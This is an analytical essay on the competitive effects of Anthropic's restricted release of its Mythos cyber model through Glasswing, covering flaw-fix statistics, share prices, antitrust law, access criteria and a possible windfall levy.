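When Cisco repairs its own routers, Cisco and its customers benefit, while repairs to shared software such as Linux also help its competitors. Anthropic's public ledger covers only repairs to shared software, because it lists flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

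Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reviewed the ledger in November. Poireault (2026) gives the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Status in the ledger on 2 November | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
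| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

By then, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, so the ledger covered about a fifth of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the result "a staggering failure".

The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck had itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also noticed that in September Anthropic's own dashboard had counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about one in eight, which is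 much higher than VulnCheck's rate but still low.

Repairs to open-source software are slow because volunteers do much of the work. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He decided 19 of them weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic is short of reviewers too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000.

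Companies fix their own code much faster than software their rivals also use. Anthropic says it has repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though some may be much smaller than a flaw in Linux. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributed this speed largely to their fixing their own code. Claude Security ran on a public model at the time, so excluded firms could also buy it. The early benefits of Mythos therefore went mostly to the firms that had it and to their customers, while repairs that also benefit rivals have come slowly.

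Some excluded firms probably got more outside help finding flaws after the launch because their admitted competitors needed less of it. Many software companies pay independent researchers for reporting flaws. Once those researchers had to compete with Mythos in the admitted firms' code, many of them looked elsewhere. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

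### Security companies compared

Most of Mosk's evidence comes from very large companies such as Microsoft and Google. An appendix lists each firm's disclosed flaws per month, which are the useful numbers for judging whether CrowdStrike gained on its rivals.

| Company | Launch partner? | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes | 5.3 | 15.0 |
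| CrowdStrike | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fortinet | No | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Rapid7 | No | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Check Point | No | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Tenable | No | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Zscaler | No | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The monthly flaw counts don't show that the launch partners pulled ahead of other security companies. The two launch partners together went from 5.4 flaws a month to 15.5, nearly three times as many, while the other five companies went from 19.4 to 30.0, an increase of about half. That difference depends entirely on Fortinet. Without it, the remaining four went from 3.4 to 10.0, which is also nearly three times as many. Some of those four may have been among the 40 or so members that Anthropic didn't name, or they may have done well with public models.

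Disclosure counts also miss many of the flaws that firms find. Mosk treats Cloudflare as a firm without access, although Anthropic's May update describes what Cloudflare found with Mythos. Cloudflare publicly disclosed no flaws in April or May, despite the 2,000 bugs it had found. It presumably fixed them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. JPMorganChase disclosed no flaws before or after the launch, so this method can't detect any gain it made.

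### Share prices

If investors thought that access would raise CrowdStrike's future profits at its rivals' expense, its shares should have risen relative to theirs when Anthropic named the partners. Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return that the wider market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

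Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The researcher estimates both from returns in earlier months, then compares the abnormal returns of admitted and excluded firms over a few days around the announcement.

Nobody appears to have published such a study for 7 April or 2 June. The closest is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which looks at 29 releases of leading AI models. From the day before a release to the day after, shares that usually move with AI outperformed shares that don't by about 1.1%, after adjusting for the market. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the difference was 0.3%. The study sorts companies by their exposure to AI, not by their access to a model, so it can't show whether access was worth anything.

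Raw share prices give mixed evidence. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% on the news of Glasswing and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. The article concluded that a seat at Anthropic's table "beats being left out of one", but gave no figures for the companies that were left out. On 9 April, two days after the launch, the whole sector fell, as CRN reported in *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The table shows this fall beside one in February that Benzinga (2026) described. The February fall followed the launch of an Anthropic security tool and had nothing to do with restricted access.

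| Company | 20 to 24 February | 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (launch partner) | −17% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks (launch partner) | −8.6% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | −11% | −11.4% |
| SentinelOne | −6% | −5.4% |

On 9 April, shares in the two launch partners fell by 5.7% on average and shares in the other two firms by 8.4%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points in the partners' favour. That is well within the normal variation of these shares. In February, when none of the four firms had Mythos, the future partners did worse than the other two by 4.3 points.

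The second date is even less useful. Anthropic didn't name the 150 organisations it admitted on 2 June, so investors couldn't tell who had gained. Palo Alto Networks published its quarterly results that evening and CrowdStrike the next day, which would have hidden any small effect. Their shares rose 57% and 64% in May, the best month ever for both, according to Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026). But both companies had Mythos before May began, and the $280 billion rally suggests that investors expected more spending on security in general.

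Even a careful event study probably wouldn't detect the windfall. If company news typically moves each of these shares by 3% a day, and there are two admitted firms and two excluded ones, the pairs' average returns would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before a researcher could rule out chance. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $6 billion, whereas the $24 million windfall in the earlier ten-firm example would move its shares by 0.024%.

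### Sales and statements to investors

Companies have told investors about rising demand, but not about sales won through access. According to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, Palo Alto Networks said on 2 June that more than 1,200 customers had asked to meet about defending against AI, and that it had held 800 such meetings in six weeks. In its results statement, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said that advances in AI had made customers treat security as more urgent. A competitor without access could have benefited from the same urgency.

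The quarter in those results ended on 30 April, 23 days after the launch, and large companies usually take months to choose a security supplier. Later quarters would be more informative if firms reported how often they beat particular rivals, but they rarely do. CrowdStrike's QuiltWorks remains the clearest case of a product that sold partly on its maker's membership.

### Complaints from those left out

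The complaints are stronger evidence that people worried about exclusion than that they lost business because of it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, described start-ups in San Francisco, technology contractors on the East Coast and allied governments scrolling down Anthropic's page and finding only a short list of American corporations. Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that keeping the best models from start-ups would harm innovation, but named no firm that had lost a customer. Tanabe (2026), of the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, warned in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* that restricted access might create gaps in competitiveness, but accepted that the restriction was still a rational way for a developer to manage risk.

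JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and Mosk counts Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as outside the scheme at that point. The chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about Mythos, and the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." Both were worried about attacks on banks. A small or foreign bank without Mythos could reasonably share that fear, but it would lose business to JPMorganChase only if the fear led customers to move their money.

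Access widened on 2 June, but it's unclear whether complaints contributed. Anthropic said it had worked with the security industry and the US government on that expansion, which reached other countries. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign users altogether. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) describes how the restrictions pushed businesses towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Chinese ones. Many start-ups had already built the American models into their products, and losing something they relied on was a more concrete harm than missing an early look at Mythos.

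### How long does a head start last?

The answer depends on what the excluded firm wanted the model for and whether it could eventually get approval.

| Excluded firm | What ended the head start over it | Time after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Company doing ordinary software work | Release of Fable 5 on 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Security firm admitted in the summer, such as Sophos | Access to Mythos 5 | About 9 weeks or more |
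| Security firm that waited for open applications | New programme on 6 October | 26 weeks, plus the wait for a decision |
| Firm that can use only open-weight models | An equal open-weight model | Probably 6 months or more |

Partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the launch, so each of these periods should be about a month longer.

The last row is an estimate based on how far open-weight models usually lag. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier, according to Mosk. Leicht puts developers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the leaders. With those lags, counted from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August 2026 and January 2027. The later dates are more likely because Mythos was unusually far ahead of the public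 models at its release. Anthropic's June forecast for rival developers implies a date between December 2026 and June 2027.

However, the admitted firms moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June and have since moved to Mythos 5.2. A competitor that depends on open-weight models may catch up with each model after about six months and still always be six months behind. For that competitor, how often the admitted firms get a new model matters more than how long each head start lasts.

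### A comparison that would identify the windfall

The best way to measure the effect of access would be to compare similar firms just inside and just outside the admission line. CrowdStrike and a two-person consultancy differ in too many ways for a useful comparison. But under Anthropic's October rules, a small testing firm without other proof of standing needs a business registration at least a year old, so firms registered 13 months ago could be compared with otherwise identical firms registered 11 months ago, which can't yet qualify. If sales jump after approval only at the older firms, access is the likely reason. However, the younger firms qualify a month later, which leaves little time for a difference to appear.

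Anthropic's June standard would allow a longer comparison, between vendors whose failure might affect slightly more than 100 million people and those whose failure might affect slightly fewer. This would require Anthropic to release its estimates and the names of the firms it turned down. The comparison would also work only if Anthropic had used 100 million as a cutoff, and it said only that most of the new members exceeded that number.

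Even a perfect comparison of this kind would overstate the windfall, because the gap between admitted and excluded firms includes what the excluded firms lost as well as what the admitted firms gained. In the earlier example of ten equal firms, each admitted firm has 12.6% of the market and each excluded firm has 9.3%, a difference of 3.3 points. Under general release each would have 10%, so each admitted firm gained only 2.6 points from the exclusion. The comparison would also count any cost savings that an admitted firm would have kept if everyone had the model.

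A better test would follow an admitted firm while its rivals' access changes. Suppose that CrowdStrike won 50% of its contests with Sophos before it had Mythos, 55% while only CrowdStrike had it, and 50% again once Sophos had it too. The profit on those extra wins would be windfall, as long as CrowdStrike's results against rivals that stayed excluded didn't also fall back when Sophos gained access. Security companies often record which competitor they beat or lost to, so the data may well exist.

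Safety may not have been the only reason Anthropic admitted so few firms. Leicht points out that the company was also short of computing power. If it couldn't have served every customer in April anyway, some firms would have gone without Mythos even under general release, so the safety restriction isn't responsible for all of the admitted firms' gains.

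## Can competition law or wider admission prevent the advantage?

Competition law probably can't remove the advantage. A developer is usually free to choose its customers, and a court would take years to rule on a head start that lasts for months. Wider admission works better, because an admitted firm loses its advantage once its rivals have the same model. But each new user adds a risk of leaks or misuse, so a developer can't admit everyone.

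### Singh's case against Glasswing

Madhavi Singh argued in a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago site on competition policy, that Glasswing's members may be breaching Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. She wrote that they may do so by privately exchanging technical data and best practices, which could lead them to behave more alike in the market. They may also be taking part in a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, in which several firms agree to keep another from something it needs.

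Singh argues that Google can repair its browser before its rivals can repair theirs, and that CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security companies lack. The browser example is weaker now, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was also using Mythos by May. The point about security companies is stronger. But whether an advantage over competitors is illegal depends on how it arose.

### Choosing customers and agreeing to exclude

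American law generally lets a firm choose its customers, as Anthropic would if it decided by itself to supply CrowdStrike and not Sophos. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains that a firm can lawfully refuse to deal even with its rivals, so long as it makes the choice alone.

Suppose instead that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had told Anthropic they would join only if Sophos stayed out, and Anthropic had agreed. Two competitors would then have combined to deny a needed tool to a third. Courts can condemn that kind of boycott *per se*, without asking whether it did any good.

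Glasswing rests on agreements, as Singh says, because every member accepted Anthropic's terms, but most of these agreements are between a supplier and a customer. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a case about a telephone company that had dropped one contractor for another, the Supreme Court limited the *per se* rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. The boycott claim is weak without evidence that Glasswing's members chose one another or asked Anthropic to leave anyone out, and no such evidence has emerged. Google and Microsoft complicate this a little because they also compete with Anthropic in selling AI. An investigator would want to know who suggested each member.

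A firm acting alone can still break the law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which can include a dominant firm's refusal to supply its rivals. Technology companies often defend themselves by quoting the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* ruling on a trader's right to choose its customers. Michael Kades, speaking as a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, called this quotation selective, because a refusal meant to create or maintain a monopoly may be illegal. Some courts have also rejected the refusal-to-deal standard that most favours defendants. Koren Wong-Ervin, an antitrust lawyer, counts a 2025 ruling in the government's case against Apple as the fifth recent decision to do so.

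A Section 2 case against Anthropic would still be difficult. Anthropic had the best flaw-finding model in April, but courts look for market power that lasts longer than a few months. Its share of business spending on access to AI models was 40% in 2025, according to figures in Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), and American courts rarely find a monopoly below half of a market. Anthropic also sells its own security scanner, so it had some reason to hold security companies back. But it gave Mythos to CrowdStrike, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to monopolise computer security.

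### Can safety justify an agreement?

The Supreme Court decided in 1911 that Section 1 bans only unreasonable restraints of trade, as *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) recounts. Courts therefore judge most agreements under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit, and the plaintiff can answer that the defendant could have achieved it with less harm.

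However, the benefit has to concern competition. A society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate their releases. One reply in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case to argue that agencies shouldn't offset harm to competition with benefits of other kinds.

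On that view, Anthropic couldn't defend Glasswing by pointing to the crimes it prevented. It may have a better defence, though nobody appears to have tried it. Anthropic wasn't planning a general release, and if the only alternative to giving fifty users access was giving it to nobody, the restricted release brought a new product to market, which is a benefit to competition in the ordinary sense. An excluded firm could reply that Anthropic had other options, because in October it opened applications under rules that a small testing firm can meet, and it could have done so in April. A shortage of computing power might partly explain the delay.

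The bigger obstacle is that antitrust cases are slow. Besanson says they take five to ten years, while the head starts discussed here lasted between nine weeks and about six months. A court could still award damages afterwards, and that threat might make a developer more careful. But the excluded firm would have to prove its losses, and so far nobody has produced that evidence.

### Sharing information about flaws

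Singh's other charge concerns the information members share with each other. The Justice Department has warned that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices, and a private group of powerful companies is a natural place to look for illegal exchanges. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that nine days after the launch, the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on information-sharing.

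However, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange details of threats, vulnerabilities and defences for security purposes without breaching antitrust law. It doesn't protect boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. The Act probably covers CrowdStrike telling Cisco about a flaw in shared software, but it doesn't cover a decision about who gets Mythos. Advice on running the model is harder to classify, because a tip that cuts false alarms helps defenders but is also worth money to a company that sells flaw-finding.

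Congress gave the Act an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before briefly reviving it, so companies can't safely rely on it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress could model an exemption for AI safety work on the one in the Act. Singh prefers a supervised forum, a planned AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Supervision would make the exchanges less private, but an excluded firm could join the centre and still have no access to the model.

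### Asking the Justice Department first

Singh proposes a business review letter as the remedy for Glasswing. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Singh wants the review to cover what information members exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. Officials could also examine whether security required so much exclusion.

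In April this remedy wasn't available in practice. The department's letter programme had been inactive since 2021 and restarted only on 8 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) explains. Replies used to take three to six months. If Anthropic had applied on the day of the restart, a three-month wait would have ended on 8 October, two days after Anthropic opened applications. Singh points out that the department moved faster during COVID-19, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment, but Morrison Foerster warns that the department is now short of staff.

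A letter also mainly reassures the company that requests it. Sophos could still sue, because the letter doesn't bind courts or private litigants, though the letter itself would help Sophos only if officials attached useful conditions. General guidance might help more, since developers could read it before drawing up a list. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for views on new guidance in February 2026. They had withdrawn the previous guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, and the free-market think tank CEI complained about this. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption from antitrust law, but many thought guidance or prompt review letters would help.

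The AI companies have made a much broader request. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for rival developers to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

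Developers have some reason to want clearer antitrust rules. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased models. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such worries can deter even clearly useful cooperation. An exemption for developers would address that problem but wouldn't help a security company that can't get access.

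### When the government draws up the list

The Sherman Act doesn't apply to the federal government, so an excluded firm can't use it to sue officials over their choices. A developer that obeys a government order can argue that it made no agreement. A hint from officials gives much weaker protection than an order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. The White House calls its Gold Eagle programme voluntary, so a developer that agreed with competitors to follow its advice would be in a similar position to the oil companies.

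Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also gives companies a statutory defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement for national defence. The government supervises these companies, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. This requirement would help an excluded firm, because the Attorney General would have to consider whether more firms could be admitted.

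Otherwise the excluded firm has to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary under administrative law, which is hard to do without published criteria or reasons. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog has sued the administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models. An official list might not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to the White House.

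### The position in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical progress, share the benefit fairly with consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which can include refusing to supply. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform. It is less clear whether the company may also refuse access that would endanger other people's computers.

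The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by stopping the largest platforms from favouring their own services. But the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition can itself reduce the risks of AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

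### Neutral access

A neutrality rule would require developers to treat similar customers alike, even if no one had made an unlawful agreement. Ramzanali and Rajan proposed one for AI in January 2026, modelled on the rules that stop internet providers from slowing down competing services. Ramzanali and Wheeler made the same case in May. Both proposals aim to stop developers from using their control of a model to favour their own applications, and gated models are not their main focus.

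The draft law in *AI Neutrality* prohibits unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers. It covers price, speed and the versions of a model that a customer can get, so it would apply to gated release. It also covers customers that have invested in the developer, and would prohibit favouring them when computing power is scarce, as it was at Anthropic. Four of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic would have had to show that it picked these four because their software mattered, which would have been easy for Microsoft, the maker of Windows.

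Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for misuse and security risks, but their draft clause provides that the law doesn't *require* a developer to protect against malicious activity. They presumably meant that it doesn't *prevent* a developer from doing so. Even a corrected clause wouldn't settle whether Anthropic could keep out almost everybody, not just suspects. A court would still have to decide whether Sophos and CrowdStrike were similarly situated.

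### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

The best-documented case of an AI developer refusing to supply a customer had nothing to do with safety. Windsurf, which made a popular AI coding tool, had annual revenue of about $100 million by April 2025, and many of its users relied on Anthropic's Claude. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

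An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". When a journalist asked about the decision two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had another reason not to help Windsurf, which competed with its own Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, another company bought it, and the tool now offers Claude again.

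In Windsurf's case, an outsider can rule out danger as the reason for denying access, because other customers could still buy the same models and nobody had accused Windsurf of misuse. The developer of a gated model refuses nearly everyone, so an outsider needs other evidence to judge why it refused a particular customer.

| What to check | Windsurf in 2025 | A refusal for safety |
|---|---|---|
| What happened just before it? | News that a competitor would buy the customer | A test of the model, or a sign of misuse |
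| Who else does it affect? | One customer | Everyone who fails the same requirement |
| What did the developer offer instead? | Little, at five days' notice | A safeguarded version or closer monitoring |
| What would restore access? | Apparently, a different owner | Better security or a safer model |

Glasswing looks much more like the right-hand column. Anthropic had tested the model, and it admitted its competitors Google and Microsoft. But a developer with a real safety reason for a short list can still fill the places with companies it favors. The best evidence would be a record of every application, with the reason for each decision. An auditor could read it without making any company's security weaknesses public.

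### Besanson's three duties

Besanson proposes rules written specifically for gated models. A developer would have to publish its reasons for restricting access, submit its list of approved users to an audit, and include everyone with a comparable legitimate need. It would also have to publish the technical conditions for wider release and review them regularly, which is a form of conditional release. If the developer met all these duties, its gate would be presumed to be a genuine safety measure.

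Besanson thinks Glasswing already met the conditions in April, because Anthropic had published its purpose, admitted direct competitors and committed itself to broad release once it had safeguards. That view is too generous about how participants were selected. The presence of Google and Microsoft suggests that Anthropic wasn't using the access restrictions against its own rivals, but it doesn't show that CrowdStrike's rivals were treated fairly. Sophos had much the same need for the model as CrowdStrike, and nobody outside Anthropic is known to have audited the selection.

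The rules might not apply to Glasswing. They bind a developer only if four conditions all hold, including a score above 0.5 for how widely it competes with its own customers. Besanson gives Anthropic 0.30 in cybersecurity, yet designates it "conditionally". The duties should apply to any gated model that competing companies use. The threshold makes sense for a developer that might favour its own products, but CrowdStrike would gain over Sophos even if Anthropic sold no security product.

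### Three approaches to admission

Differential access means deciding who gets a powerful AI model so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The idea was developed for AI in cybersecurity before Glasswing, and it has three forms.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the model | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low-risk models | Everybody, with extra help for important defenders | Fable 5, because of its safeguards |
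| Manage access | Medium-risk and some high-risk models | Vetted users, with fewer limits for those who prove more | OpenAI's tiers, and Anthropic's from October |
| Deny by default | The most dangerous models | A few selected defenders | Glasswing in April |

A developer can test a model to help decide how many users to admit. The UK's AI Security Institute grades cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), and a higher score calls for fewer users. The developer then considers how safely each defender could handle the model and how many other people depend on that defender. A large maker of operating systems does well on both counts. A water company may not be able to handle the model safely, even though criminals often attack such companies.

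Managed access can still favour large firms. A typical design gives major security vendors nearly full use of the model and gives start-ups a more restricted version. Unfair tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations and may invite lawsuits. Denying access too widely also creates a security risk, because attackers may steal the model or build their own while most defenders are unprepared.

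### How risk grows with the list

Suppose that each admitted organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one such incident is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each approved organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of a security breach each year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 5% a year for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, and later applicants may well be less secure than the first fifty.

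Not every incident would be a disaster, because a thief is more likely to steal a login than the model itself if the model stays on the developer's servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that a developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit use and cancel access, which it can't do once people can download the model. Anthropic's caps on users per organisation should also reduce the number of logins to steal.

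To remove the windfall, however, the developer only has to admit the firms that compete with one another, not the whole world. The table adds the 0.1% risk to the earlier market of ten equal firms, in which the model raises a product's quality by 0.3.

| Firms admitted | Share of each admitted firm | Share of each excluded firm | Chance of an incident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
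| 5 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10.0% | none excluded | 1.0% |

Admitting the other eight firms raises the chance of an incident by 0.8 percentage points and eliminates the windfall. Admitting only seven of them is almost as risky, and it leaves the excluded firm worse off than when only two firms had the model. A developer that admits firms gradually can therefore hurt those still waiting, even as the total windfall shrinks.

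This suggests a developer should admit firms market by market. When it accepts one security company, it could invite that company's direct competitors to apply at the same time, under the same security rules. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for AI, though Besanson's proposed duty to include everyone with a comparable need comes close. This approach would work best in markets with few firms. Thousands of small consultancies do penetration testing, and admitting all of them would add much more risk. Some competitors may also be too dangerous to admit, and they would stay at a disadvantage.

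### Published criteria

An excluded firm can't tell whether a developer has treated it fairly unless it knows the criteria for access. Publishing them also makes lobbying less useful. Anthropic's October rules are a large improvement in this respect.

The choice of criteria matters as much as publishing them. Anthropic's June standard, based on how many people an attack could affect, made sense while places were scarce. But small companies aren't more likely to leak the model just because they are small, so once there is enough computing power to admit them, a size requirement protects large firms without making anyone safer. Requirements about secure logins, trained staff and past conduct suit the danger better.

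Criminals can also use the criteria to learn what to fake. A gang can register a company and wait a year, so a registration date is weak evidence on its own. Accredited testers and verifiable clients are harder to fake, which is presumably why Anthropic asks small firms for those too.

Toh and Jain prefer that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the tiers of access and publish its criteria and the evidence it needs. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow and use crude thresholds. An independent body would also take the decision away from a developer with customers to please. But the American centre's informal reporting to the White House shows that the body's independence would need legal protection.

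### Limits on purpose

Singh wants officials to check that Glasswing members use the model to protect their systems, not to improve what they sell. Anthropic's April terms did some of this, but membership still helped CrowdStrike sell its services. Enforcement is also difficult because a developer inspecting members' use of the model can't easily separate safety work from product work.

Purpose limits reduce the danger of approving more users. If a hospital has approval only to check its own software, a request from it to attack a bank stands out. But purpose limits can also block useful work. The April ban on using Mythos for clients prevented a windfall. Letting both CrowdStrike and Sophos offer the service would also have prevented one, and clients would have benefited from the model and the competition. A ban on commercial services therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure, until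 the developer can admit the main competitors.

### Access through a shared provider

Some organisations will never pass the vetting or won't have staff who can use the model, but they can buy a service from an approved provider. The developer then vets and monitors one provider, which may serve a thousand clients. For the most dangerous models, the developer or a government could keep the model to itself and run tests on other organisations' systems.

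Having an approved provider run the model works well for a rural hospital, which wants its security flaws fixed and doesn't care who runs the model, but badly for a small security consultancy, which would have to buy from a competitor and perhaps reveal its clients. A non-profit provider that doesn't compete with its users would avoid the problem. The developer could also require its providers to serve competitors on the same terms as other customers, much as American law requires some manufacturers of restricted drugs to sell samples to their rivals.

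A shared provider would also be a tempting target, because a thief who broke into it might learn about the flaws of a thousand clients, compared with perhaps twenty at a consultancy. The provider would need much stronger security than any of its clients, and the developer should limit how long the provider keeps their results.

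## Would a levy on the windfall work?

A levy could recover some of the windfall, but only crudely. Nobody can observe what CrowdStrike would have earned if Sophos had also had Mythos. A tax office would have to use a substitute measure, and the obvious ones would all charge some firms for something other than the windfall. Auctioning places avoids the measurement problem but favours applicants with money. A modest fee per place, with exemptions, is probably the most workable version.

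A *windfall levy* is a charge on the profit that approved firms earn because others are excluded. Five choices define it, and the table gives one possible version.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Base (what the levy falls on) | An admitted firm's profit, minus what it would have earned under general release |
| Rate | 50% |
| Payer | The admitted firm, not the developer |
| Period | From the firm's first use of the model until its rivals can use an equal one |
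| Use of proceeds | Help for excluded firms |

Nobody appears to have proposed this levy for AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a windfall profits tax among the taxes that AI companies and their business users would pay. Some American proposals would tax the windfall profits of AI companies themselves, according to *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Gordon and Patel). But a general tax on AI profits would tax CrowdStrike at the same rate whether or not Sophos had the model.

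### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a promise rather than a tax, despite the similar name. AI developers would commit to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that they couldn't earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. They would sign early, while such profits are unlikely and the promise has a low expected cost. The amount a developer owes would depend on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

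| Part of the profit, as a share of world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

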